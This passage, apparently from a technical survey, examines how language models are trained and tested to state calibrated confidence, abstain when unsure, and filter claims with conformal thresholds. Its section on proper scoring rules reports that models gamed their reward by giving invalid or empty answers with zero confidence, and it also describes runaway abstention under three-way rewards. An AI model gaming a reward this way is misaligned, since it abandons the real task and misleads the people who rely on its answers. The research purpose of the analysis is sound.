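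$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which gives it p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance has 0.09.

This reward weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to a reward for correctness alone but only 0.0075 to this one.

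Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score can give the model a reason to answer badly. The expected reward for an honest model becomes

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 at p = 0.5. An answer that is certainly wrong, stated with zero confidence, earns exactly 0. The model would therefore do better by giving a nonsense answer than by giving its best answer, and this is true whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

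Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this problem: at every confidence q, the penalty for a correct answer must exceed the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for correctness. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without bound as q approaches zero. With the logarithmic score, a larger reward for correctness therefore narrows the range of probabilities of being correct at which nonsense has a higher expected reward than a real attempt, but can't eliminate it.

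One experiment used a guessing game in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated with 0% accuracy. With the Brier score, it got 34% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't resort to invalid answers, and its accuracy was only about 3 percentage points lower than with the Brier score. The reward still needs a correctness term. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration across the whole reply, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

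### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack information it needed. For each question, the model wrote 32 replies, each with reasoning, an answer, an analysis of possible doubts and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

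The tests of the trained model used HotpotQA, with both paragraphs present, and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. The table compares the trained model with the starting model and with a model trained only for correctness. It also shows results for the correctness-only model when its confidence comes from a separate classifier or from the token probabilities of its answer.

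| | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| with answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

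RLCR greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Its advantage for setting a threshold there is small, though, because the answer's token probability ranked the answers slightly better, and a designer could correct the scale of that probability with a calibration set. On the other six datasets, RLCR's ranking was clearly better, at 0.68 compared with 0.60.

The model's stated confidence is still unreliable on unfamiliar questions. RLCR's ECE was 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model got 12% right, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. If the gaps within each dataset all run in one direction, the model was much too confident on SimpleQA, averaging about 46%, and not nearly confident enough on CommonsenseQA, averaging about 61%.

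Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis of doubts. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the six other datasets. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the others. RLCR also improved calibration in other models. On the six other datasets, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.20 with RLCR and 0.48 with a correctness reward, while Qwen3-8B had 0.17 and 0.29.

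Later comparisons are less favourable to RLCR. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), average confidence after RLCR training exceeded accuracy by 23 percentage points on a hard mathematics set and by 52 points on NQOpen, a set of open factual questions outside the training topics. Adding supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning reduced ECE to 12% on the mathematics set and 31% on NQOpen. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that even after RLCR training, stated confidence clusters at a few values shared by correct and wrong answers, whereas Damani and colleagues' model used most of the scale. RLCR's benefits therefore seem to depend on the starting model and the training data.

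### Rewarding "I don't know"

A developer can also reward abstention directly. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In its experiments, a reward that only separated correct answers from all other responses quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-way reward kept it at a meaningful level.

The difference arises because training samples several replies to a question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose one of eight replies is correct, five are wrong and two abstain. The average reward is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5, so abstaining is 0.5 above average and becomes more likely. If five replies are correct and one is wrong, the average is +0.5 and abstaining becomes less likely. Abstention grows on questions where wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Under a reward of 1 for correct replies and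 0 for everything else, abstaining never scores above average.

The same comparison can make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed three-way rewards caused excessive abstention early in training, from which the model didn't recover. Many groups at that stage contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and training on these groups reinforces abstaining. A smaller reward for abstention doesn't necessarily help, because this kind of training often divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. With six wrong replies and two abstentions, abstaining gets +1.73 and a wrong answer gets −0.58, whether the reward for abstaining is 0 or −0.9. Once the model abstains on nearly everything, it produces few correct answers to reinforce.

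The two papers used the same basic reward but reported opposite outcomes, possibly because their models differed in how many of the training questions they could answer at the start. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the size of the abstention reward controls the trade-off between higher accuracy and fewer hallucinations.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When it was instructed to state its confidence and never abstain, it had an AUROC of 0.61 and an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA, and 0.59 and 0.35 elsewhere. They argue that such a reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being correct is above or below one half. That is a good reason not to use the reward to train a confidence score for several thresholds. But the model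 was tested on stating its confidence, which it hadn't been trained to do, and wasn't allowed to abstain, so the results don't show how well it chose when to abstain.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

A lower calibration error doesn't show whether a model has learned to predict if its answer is correct, or only how strongly it will favor an answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) separated these two possibilities in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*.

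The experiments used ten small open-weight models, which answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (science and other academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and generated arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and arithmetic each had a four-option and a ten-option version, making five question sets in total. About 90% of each set was used for training, and each category was used only for training or only for testing. The medical test questions, for example, all came from the ophthalmology, physiology and skin categories.

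For each question, Yax and colleagues recorded the probability the original model gave to the correct option, which they call its accuracy on that question. They also measured its output consistency, or how concentrated its probabilities were on one option:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. With four options at 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is correct, accuracy is 0.97. If it is wrong, accuracy is 0.01 and consistency is still 0.88.

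Yax and colleagues then trained a copy of each model, with a linear probe on its final activations, to predict the original's accuracy before the original answered. The copy could no longer answer questions, so an operator would need to run both models. They repeated each training run five times.

Training greatly improved the predictions. Before training, the confidence that models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test questions. After training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.73. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of training, because the method of measuring confidence also changed.

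On the medical test questions, the predictions for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on questions the model reliably got right, but also on many it reliably got wrong. It never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, even though the model's accuracy was close to zero on many questions. On arithmetic with four options, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

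The other models mostly followed the same pattern. The table gives the average correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency, so a positive figure means confidence tracked accuracy more closely than it tracked consistency.

| Training questions | Test questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five sets | −0.13 |

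Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions are to the training questions. The arithmetic test category was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training categories included harder multiplications as well as addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers. None of the MMLU-Pro training subjects is as close to philosophy. For each of the 38,581 test questions, they measured the distance in meaning to the 100 nearest training questions. As the distance grew, predictions moved away from accuracy and towards consistency, with a correlation of 0.49.

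The order of learning supports this account. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, predictions first tracked consistency on both training and test questions. With more training, they tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still tracked consistency on the test questions. The models had learned which training questions they got wrong, but not a general way to recognise errors.

A probe at the end of the network may simply read the answer probabilities the model is about to produce. To test this, Yax and colleagues retrained every model with the probe in the middle of the network. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the difference between how closely predictions tracked consistency and how closely they tracked accuracy stayed about the same. On arithmetic, where predictions had tracked accuracy more closely than consistency, that advantage fell from 0.27 to 0.02. These results make it unlikely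 that the probe simply reads the output probabilities, and suggest that tracking accuracy depends on later layers.

### Why repeated errors stay hidden

A score that tracks consistency can be perfectly calibrated and still miss every error the model makes consistently. If a model is equally consistent on 100 questions and right on 80 of them, a confidence of 0.8 on every question is perfectly calibrated. But like the invented scorer A from the first section, it gives everything the same score, so it can't separate the 20 errors from the correct answers. Repeated sampling has the same limitation.

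Yax and colleagues argue that such errors may be undetectable from a model's internal state. A model trained on text that contains mistakes can be as confident in a false claim as in a true one, and both may produce the same internal signal. Their experiment shows only that they didn't find a general signal of error with this training. They tested small models, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on multiple-choice questions without reasoning. A larger model that works through a problem may detect a contradiction.

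For multiple-choice questions, an operator with access to token probabilities can also calculate consistency directly. Training then helps mainly by making confidence track accuracy, which worked only on questions similar to the training data.

### How far the training carries over

Damani and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. After training on HotpotQA, their model ranked answers better on six other datasets, with AUROCs of 0.73 on TriviaQA, 0.74 on school mathematics and 0.72 on harder mathematics. The improvement was smallest on obscure facts and graduate-level science, where the AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.55.

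But the two studies tested different things. Yax and colleagues asked for a prediction before the model answered and compared it with both accuracy and consistency. Damani and colleagues asked for confidence after the model reasoned and answered, and compared it only with correctness. Consistent answers are more often correct, so a model that learned to report only its consistency would also have an AUROC above 0.5 on new topics. Better ranking on unfamiliar questions is therefore compatible with Yax and colleagues' finding.

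Another test by Damani and colleagues suggests that their model wasn't simply reporting how often it gave each answer. They sampled several replies to each question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. If each answer's confidence matched its share of the replies, the total would be 1. The total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar questions, because the model stated high confidence in answers that contradicted one another. An operator could catch some of those errors by sampling again and comparing the answers.

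Neither study measured how well trained confidence separates correct from wrong answers on questions where the model gives the same answer every time. Calculating AUROC on only those questions would show whether reasoning and a calibration reward can expose repeated errors on new topics.

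## Stress tests under changed conditions

A threshold set on labelled answers has a guarantee only while new answers are exchangeable with the labelled ones. Several kinds of change can break this condition, and nothing in the calculation will show it:

- Users may ask harder questions or move to new subjects.
- The operator may switch to a model that gives higher scores to its false claims, or to a claim splitter that divides answers differently. A splitter that turns one compound statement into three claims gives the filter three scores instead of one.
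- Answers may contain more false statements that closely resemble true ones.
- The provider may change serving settings, such as the temperature or the number of bits that store each weight. The questions and the training stay the same, but the probabilities behind the scores change.

### A harder mix of questions

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds on science exam questions split equally among easy, medium and hard, then tests them on a mix that is 50% hard and 17% easy. The limit on the error rate among reported answers was 10%. Qwen3-4B exceeded it in 47% of trials on the harder mix, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. Its average error rate on the harder mix was still 9.9%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so most of the excesses were small.

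Part of the effect comes from the definition of difficulty, which used the same confidence score as the threshold. When another model's scores defined difficulty, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 31% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each of the three difficulty levels reduced this to 2%.

### Raw confidence scores on other tasks and languages

Thresholds without a conformal guarantee have the same problem. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 confidence scores on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They used 500 labelled answers to choose a threshold that would flag a target share of wrong answers, then measured the share of wrong answers it flagged on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They repeated this for every target from 0 to 100% and averaged the gaps between the target and measured shares. The table gives the average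 gap for Llama-3-8B, in percentage points, by the source of the labelled answers.

| Score | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Length-normalised probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| Degree score | 4.1 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Verbal confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

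P(True) was as reliable as semantic entropy with labelled answers from TriviaQA, but it missed its target by about 25 points on average with labelled answers from mathematics. A designer who wanted to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only 55%, or might catch nearly all and withhold many more correct answers. Semantic entropy was one of only four scores, out of 19, that stayed within 10 points of the target for both models and all three sources. Verbal confidence did badly even on familiar questions, probably because the stated figures cluster at a few values.

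Bakman and colleagues also varied the prompts. Earlier chat messages and typing errors hardly affected how well most scores ranked answers. Telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation made the ranking worse, especially for scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, and less so for scores based on agreement among repeated answers. An operator who adds such an instruction to improve a product's tone may therefore weaken its error detection.

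*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests calibration across language groups covering eight languages. When the calibration and test languages differed, the paper's method had an expected calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. When a variant of the method that uses token probabilities was fitted on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another, it did worse than the uncorrected probabilities.

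### Filtering answers written from references

Many products give the model reference text to answer from, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested conformal filtering on such answers. They used three sets of questions:

- requests for biographies of 601 people, with each person's Wikipedia page as the reference
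- competition mathematics problems, with background knowledge written by GPT-5-nano
- Natural Questions, with a passage that contains the answer

GPT-5-nano split the answers into claims and labelled them, and a separate scorer rated each claim. Every question came with a suitable reference, so the tests don't cover cases where search fails to find one.

The usual measure of success, empirical factuality, is the share of filtered answers with no false claim. It counts an empty answer as a success, so Chen and colleagues added measures of usefulness. The non-empty rate N is the share of answers that keep at least one claim. Non-vacuous empirical factuality, $F_+$, is the share of those non-empty answers that contain no false claim. If F is the ordinary empirical factuality, the three are related by

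$$F_+ = 1 - \frac{1-F}{N}.$$

When F is 95%, $F_+$ is 90% if the filter empties half of the answers and 75% if it empties four fifths.

An answer can also be true, non-empty and useless, such as a biography that says only that its subject was born. Sufficient correctness is the share of answers that GPT-5-nano, given the reference, judges to contain enough correct information to answer the question. Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share among only the answers that were sufficient before filtering. If 80 of 100 answers were sufficient before filtering and 60 of them still are afterwards, sufficient correctness is 60% and conditional sufficient correctness is 75%. Filtering caused 20 of the 40 failures, and the other 20 answers were already insufficient when the model produced them.

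Filtering became much less useful at high guarantee levels, where every scorer kept only a limited share of the true claims and more answers came out empty. Giving the scorer the reference text and averaging several numerical ratings of each claim each helped keep more true claims. A larger scorer didn't reliably help. Within the Qwen3 family, a scorer with 0.6 billion parameters preserved sufficient answers as well as one with 32 billion.

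A 95% guarantee can't be taken entirely literally, because it concerns GPT-5-nano's verdicts, and two graduate students each disagreed with almost a quarter of those. On 200 claims from the biographies, the model agreed with one student 76.5% of the time and with the other 77.0%. The students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time, so the model was about as good a judge as either of them.

### Calibration on another model's claims

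Chen and colleagues compared two calibration sets for the same small models. One contained the GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand, and the other came from the small model's own answers to 50 questions. When the models were calibrated on the GPT-4 claims, factuality could fall below the target, especially at high guarantee levels, and the drop on mathematics was large.

Some scorers seemed to withstand the change when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but they deleted many more true claims. The same scorers fell short too with Llama-3.2-3B, so their success with Qwen3-4B depended on the model as well as the scoring method. Chen and colleagues conclude that calibration claims should be based on the same model and scorer that the operator will use.

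The comparison changes the labelling rules as well as the model. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective statements as correct, while GPT-5-nano was instructed to mark ambiguous claims as false. A threshold calibrated on lenient labels will look too loose under strict ones, even if the two models make the same errors. A threshold set on only 50 labelled answers can also miss its target by several points by chance, even when nothing has changed.

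### Plausible false claims

To simulate misleading content, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. They made no such replacements in the calibration answers. GPT-5-nano rewrote each selected claim as a plausible error, judged whether it might have written that error itself, and tried again if not.

Factuality fell sharply as the share of false claims grew. An answer counts as factual only if every claim left after filtering is true, so a steep fall is likely even with a good scorer. Suppose the filter catches each planted error with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of them is 90% with two errors, 77% with five and 60% with ten. On mathematics, factuality dropped quickly even when only 10% of the claims were false, which Chen and colleagues attribute to small numerical changes.

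A much higher guarantee level could raise factuality again, but the filter then deleted a large share of the true claims. These false claims are a harsher test than most ordinary errors, because a model with access to the reference wrote them to be convincing. They represent answers corrupted by misleading material better than they represent typical ones.

Chen and colleagues also tried planting false claims in the calibration set. They kept the share of planted claims in the test answers at 25% and varied the share in the calibration set. At 10%, factuality stayed far below the target. At 25%, it rose to the target, and at 50% the filter became stricter than necessary. Even at 25%, the filter left many more answers empty, most of all in mathematics, because the scorers couldn't distinguish many of the planted errors from true claims and the stricter threshold removed both. This method also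 requires knowing roughly how much misleading content to expect, which an operator facing a hostile source won't know.

### Small entailment models as scorers

Chen and colleagues compared small entailment models, which only judge whether the reference supports a claim, with language models that rate each claim. On biographies, an entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat the language models when it read the whole reference at once. This is the most encouraging result because such a small model needs less compute.

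The paper reports that the entailment model reduces computation more than a hundredfold, but its own estimates for a single pass are lower. In those estimates, gpt-oss-20b needs about 29 times as much computation as the entailment model, and Qwen3-8B about 67 times as much. In several of the experiments, the language model rated each claim five times, which would raise the first ratio to between 90 and 150 and the second to above 200.

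The advantage doesn't extend to mathematics, where the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty. The facts in a biography usually appear directly on a Wikipedia page, but background knowledge for a mathematics problem doesn't contain the intermediate steps of its solution, so a scorer that only checks for support has less to check those steps against.

### Numerical precision and temperature

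A threshold can fail even if the questions and the model stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks with fixed answer options. The tests covered 12 configurations, combining three levels of numerical precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2).

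For such questions, a conformal method returns a set of options instead of filtered text. It keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off, which is set so that the set includes the correct option with a probability of at least 90%.

Suppose three options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, and the cut-off is 0.05. The set contains all three. At a temperature of 0.5, the same raw scores give 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the third option drops out. If that option is correct, the method now fails on a question it used to get right.

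The table shows results with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5 in use, averaged over the eight models. The target was 90%.

| How the cut-off was set | MMLU-Pro: correct option in set | Options kept | CommonsenseQA: correct option in set | Options kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same configuration | 90.2% | 7.1 | 91.2% | 2.0 |
| Another configuration, average | 63.9% | 4.0 | 82.7% | 1.4 |
| Another configuration, worst | 50.8% | 2.6 | 78.9% | 1.2 |
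| All 12 configurations pooled | 68.6% | 4.4 | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Most lenient of 12 cut-offs | 91.9% | 7.5 | 91.5% | 2.1 |
| Two-stage method | 97.1% | 8.6 | 96.7% | 3.2 |

When each model used its worst mismatched cut-off on MMLU-Pro, the sets omitted the correct option 36% of the time on average, instead of the promised 10%. For one model, they included the correct option only 44.3% of the time, the lowest result. MMLU-Pro produced the largest failure, but even the matched sets there were nearly useless because they kept 7.1 of roughly 9.5 options.

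The effect was smaller on the other two benchmarks, and not always in the same direction. On DBpedia-14, where models sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, mismatched cut-offs raised Qwen2.5-7B's average success rate from 90.8% to 94.6%. An operator therefore can't fix the problem by adding a standard safety margin.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature or precision alone can cause failures. Their averages don't isolate precision, because the mismatched cut-offs always include some from other temperatures. Temperature probably causes most of the failures. On MMLU-Pro, the average with mismatched cut-offs was 64.8% when the temperature in use was 0.5, but 84.2% across all four temperatures with 4-bit weights. Salem and colleagues also report robustness to lower precision.

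An operator with access to the raw token scores can avoid the temperature problem by always computing this kind of score at the same temperature, whatever temperature the system uses to write text. That doesn't work for scores based on repeated answers, because the temperature changes the answers themselves.

### Worst-case thresholds

Pooling the labelled answers from all 12 configurations gives the 90% guarantee only on average over the pool. Doula and Mühlhäuser therefore tested two conservative repairs. The simpler one calibrates a cut-off for each configuration and always uses the most lenient. The resulting set contains every option that the correct configuration's own cut-off would have kept, so the guarantee holds in all 12. The equivalent in claim filtering is to use the strictest reporting threshold, because deleting more claims is safer there.

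The two-stage repair estimates which configuration is in use. It calibrates a cut-off for each configuration at 95%, then counts how many options each cut-off would keep for the new question. A classifier uses these 12 counts to list the plausible configurations, and the list contains the right one 95% of the time. The repair then applies the most lenient cut-off among the listed configurations. Each stage can fail 5% of the time, so the overall guarantee is 90%.

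The two-stage method kept more options than the simple worst-case rule, even though its classifier was meant to reduce unnecessary caution. The stricter 95% target in the first stage outweighed any benefit from a shorter list. For two of the eight models on MMLU-Pro, the two-stage method kept practically every option. For Gemma-2-2B on DBpedia-14, the sets grew from 3.5 of the 14 categories with a matched cut-off to 6.0 with the worst-case rule and 10.8 with the two-stage method.

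The worst-case rule appears to have little downside in the table because a temperature of 0.5 already requires a lenient cut-off. At a temperature of 2, the three options in the earlier example would have probabilities of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so a cut-off lenient enough for a temperature of 0.5 would exclude almost nothing.

### Recalibrating and reweighting

Recalibration is the most direct repair, but it can't make a score more informative. Salem and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning and kept the old threshold. The error rate among reported answers rose to 20.3%, about twice the 10% limit. Recalibration lowered it to 6.7%, but the answer rate fell from 67% to 36%.

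The new threshold is still better when errors do much more harm than correct answers do good. If an error does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the old threshold loses 69 points per 100 questions and the new one gains 12. Rewording the prompt in a formal style required no recalibration, so an operator can't tell from the size of a wording change how much it will affect calibration.

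Reweighting avoids the need for new labels. It gives each labelled question $x_i$ a weight $w(x_i)$, which is how common such questions are in use divided by how common they are in the calibration set. With $r_i$ as the lowest safe threshold for labelled answer i, the method picks the smallest τ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[r_i \le \tau] \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})\Bigr).$$

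With equal weights, the weighted conformal rule is the same as the ordinary one. Suppose 80 of 100 labelled questions are easy and 20 are hard, but users ask equal numbers of both. Each easy question gets a weight of 0.625 and each hard one 2.5, so the 20 hard questions carry half the total weight. By the standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the weighted set is worth about 64 equally weighted labels.

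In practice, the operator has to estimate the weights. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates them by comparing the embeddings of calibration prompts and new prompts. On MMLU, its method came closer to the promised success rate than the ordinary method did when the domain changed.

Reweighting works only if a given question is as likely to produce an error as before, so it can't fix the failures that Doula and Mühlhäuser found. Their questions didn't change, so every weight would be 1 and the threshold wouldn't move. The same applies when the model is replaced or false claims are planted in the answers. Reweighting also can't help with a type of question missing from the calibration set, because the set has no examples of it to weight more heavily.

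Salem and colleagues compared reweighting the old labeled set with collecting new labels when they moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to easier science questions. Under the 10% error limit, the system answered 29% of the questions with the old threshold and 38% after reweighting. With a threshold based only on new labels, it answered none of the questions with 25 labels, 28% with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. New labels therefore overtook reweighting somewhere between 50 and 100 labels. Because the old threshold was too strict for the easier questions, this test shows how many more questions reweighting lets the system answer, but not whether reweighting prevents excess errors when questions get harder.

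They also tried moving from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, and no method let the system answer anything. They attribute this to the difference between the two datasets. But thresholds based on 500 TriviaQA labels also failed, which suggests the scores were too weak to meet a 10% limit there at all.

The repairs differ mainly in what the operator has to know before the change:

| Repair | What the operator must know | What it leaves uncovered |
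|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate for each configuration | which configuration is in use, with labelled answers from it | changes that nobody announces |
| Reweight the calibration data | what the new questions look like, without labels | new models, prompts or settings, and unfamiliar types of question |
| Use the worst-case threshold | every configuration that might be used, with labelled answers from each | any configuration missing from the list |

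When a company runs its own model, it knows the configuration, so recalibration is usually the best choice. The worst-case threshold suits a company renting a model whose provider may switch between known settings without notice. On a multiple-choice test, this threshold needs only one answer key for all 12 configurations, but in free text each configuration produces different answers, which need their own labels. Reweighting is a stopgap when the mix of questions changes, until new labels arrive. For unanticipated changes, the operator has to check answers in use and correct the threshold after errors appear.

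## Tests and records of released models

Most experiments so far used models that researchers could run themselves, and newer models now outperform many of those models. Outsiders usually see only the answers from the latest commercial models. They can still learn something about a model's own confidence threshold by asking it questions with known answers, letting it decline, and counting its right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

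### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of this kind that their company, Artificial Analysis, runs on many models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated question writer based on GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones and kept those that only an expert could answer. Each answer is short, such as a date, a name or a number. Models can't search for the answer and are told in the prompt that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

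Another model grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, for which the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per ton. A reply of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If a model gives c correct, i incorrect and p partially correct answers and declines a questions, its score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+i+p+a}.$$

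A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and everything else earns 0, which implies a confidence threshold of 0.5. The prompt doesn't state this penalty, so each model has to supply its own threshold. A model that withholds an answer with a 70% chance of being right is consistent with a reasonable reading of the prompt, but it lowers its expected score by 0.4 points.

The scoring also gives no credit for hedging. The grading instructions include a question about who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment. In the sample reply, the model says it doesn't know but that it could have been either of two philosophers, one of whom is the right answer. This counts as not attempted, so a model that gives a useful guess with a warning gets the same score as one that gives no answer.

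At launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, answering 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered more questions correctly, 39%, but got about 49% wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for errors, so that a model that answers every question and gets half right would score 25 instead of 0. But that would lower the implied confidence threshold for answering to one third, which is hard to justify for questions about law and health.

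### The hallucination rate and the error rate

Artificial Analysis also publishes a figure called the hallucination rate, which Jackson and colleagues define as

$$\frac{i}{i+p+a}.$$

This figure is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right. It is easily confused with the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which also counts correct answers in the denominator. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as in this invented example of two models that give no partial answers.

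| | Knowledgeable model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57% | 20% |
| Wrong | 37% | 22% |
| Declined | 6% | 58% |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 28% |
| Error rate among answers given | 39% | 52% |
| Net score | 20 | −2 |

The cautious model's hallucination rate is about a third of the knowledgeable model's, but more than half of the answers it gives are wrong. It also isn't the better choice for users who particularly want to avoid errors. It is more useful to them than the knowledgeable model only if a wrong answer does at least 2.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and in that case both models are worse than no answers at all.

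The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%. If the next version learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline and nothing else changes, the hallucination rate rises to 20/40, or 50%, although the error rate among its answers falls from 33% to 25%.

The hallucination rate is more useful for comparing models with the same accuracy, because the model with the lower rate then also gives fewer wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues compare models this way when they call Claude 4.5 Haiku, with a rate of 26%, more reliable than similarly accurate models. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly. Grok 4 had a rate of 64% but gave about as many right answers as wrong ones, at 39% each.

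### Version 1.1 and its leaders

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026, with 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, along with 600 that it had published. It then added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

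Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard had these leaders on 1 November 2026. The words in brackets are the models' reasoning settings.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |
| Correct answers | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
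| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The error rate among answers given isn't one of these measures, but it follows from them if partial answers are few. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. That is 24% of the questions it answered. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the net score and the hallucination rate together determine the percentage correct, c:

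$$c - 0.11\,(100-c) = 54, \qquad c = \frac{65}{1.11} \approx 59.$$

It got about 4.6% of all the questions wrong, or about 7% of those it answered. The two models make very different trade-offs, so the choice between them depends on how harmful an error is. The table gives each model's value per 100 questions, counting a correct answer as 1.

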